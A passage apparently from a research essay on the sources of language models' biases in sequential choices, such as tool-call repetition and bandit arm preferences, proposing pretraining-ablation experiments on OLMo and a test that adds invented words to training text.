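Action loops depend partly on the prompt. With the same weights, Qwen3-8B repeated its latest tool call far more often when the prompt omitted that call. Training may still explain why a model repeats a call that is in the prompt.

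The preference for moving up and right has no established source. English might contribute, since it runs from left to right and "up" often has a positive meaning. Counting direction words in the training text would be a poor test, because "right" also means "correct". The fixed maps may also explain part of the preference. A useful first step would be to ask the base and post-trained versions of one open model for a random direction, as West and Potts did with numbers.

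### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study that counts or alters pretraining text and then measures a language model's sequential choices. OLMo makes such a study possible because its training text is public. The experiment could have four steps:

1. Search Dolma for passages in which people try several options and report the results, such as repair forums and game logs. Count how often they switch after a failure, and how often the writer already knew the answer.
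2. Return to a late saved copy of OLMo and repeat the rest of its training without one kind of passage, such as those by writers who already knew the answer. Train a control model without the same amount of unrelated text.
3. Repeat both versions with several random seeds.
4. Test the resulting base models on bandits, then give them all identical post-training and test them again.

If self-delusion causes frequency bias, removing passages by informed writers from the training text should make the model less likely to choose the most frequent action, and removing unrelated text should not. Testing before and after post-training would show whether the difference remains after post-training. For OLMo 7B, the last 7 percent of training is about 170 billion tokens, eight times as many as in the *Pythia* experiment.

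Invented words would allow a cleaner test of whether preferences for certain names come from the training text. Researchers could train one model on text with added sentences that use "velmic" in praise and "tordal" in complaints, train a second model on the same text with the two words swapped, and then name the arms of a bandit after the two words. If each model first chose the word its own text had used in praise, the added sentences must be the cause. Researchers could vary the number of added sentences to measure how much text it takes to create a preference, and give the preferred arm lower rewards to measure how long the preference lasts.

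The number of retrained models matters more than the number of bandit runs. A thousand runs of one model measure its bias precisely but cannot show whether training with another random seed would have produced the same bias.

Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions depended on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text, but mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters and only after 45 percent of training. An experiment on a very small model could therefore miss an effect that would appear in a larger model. None of the language models in the four kinds of test above was a reasoning model, so the experiment would also need a version in which the retrained models learn to reason at length before they choose.
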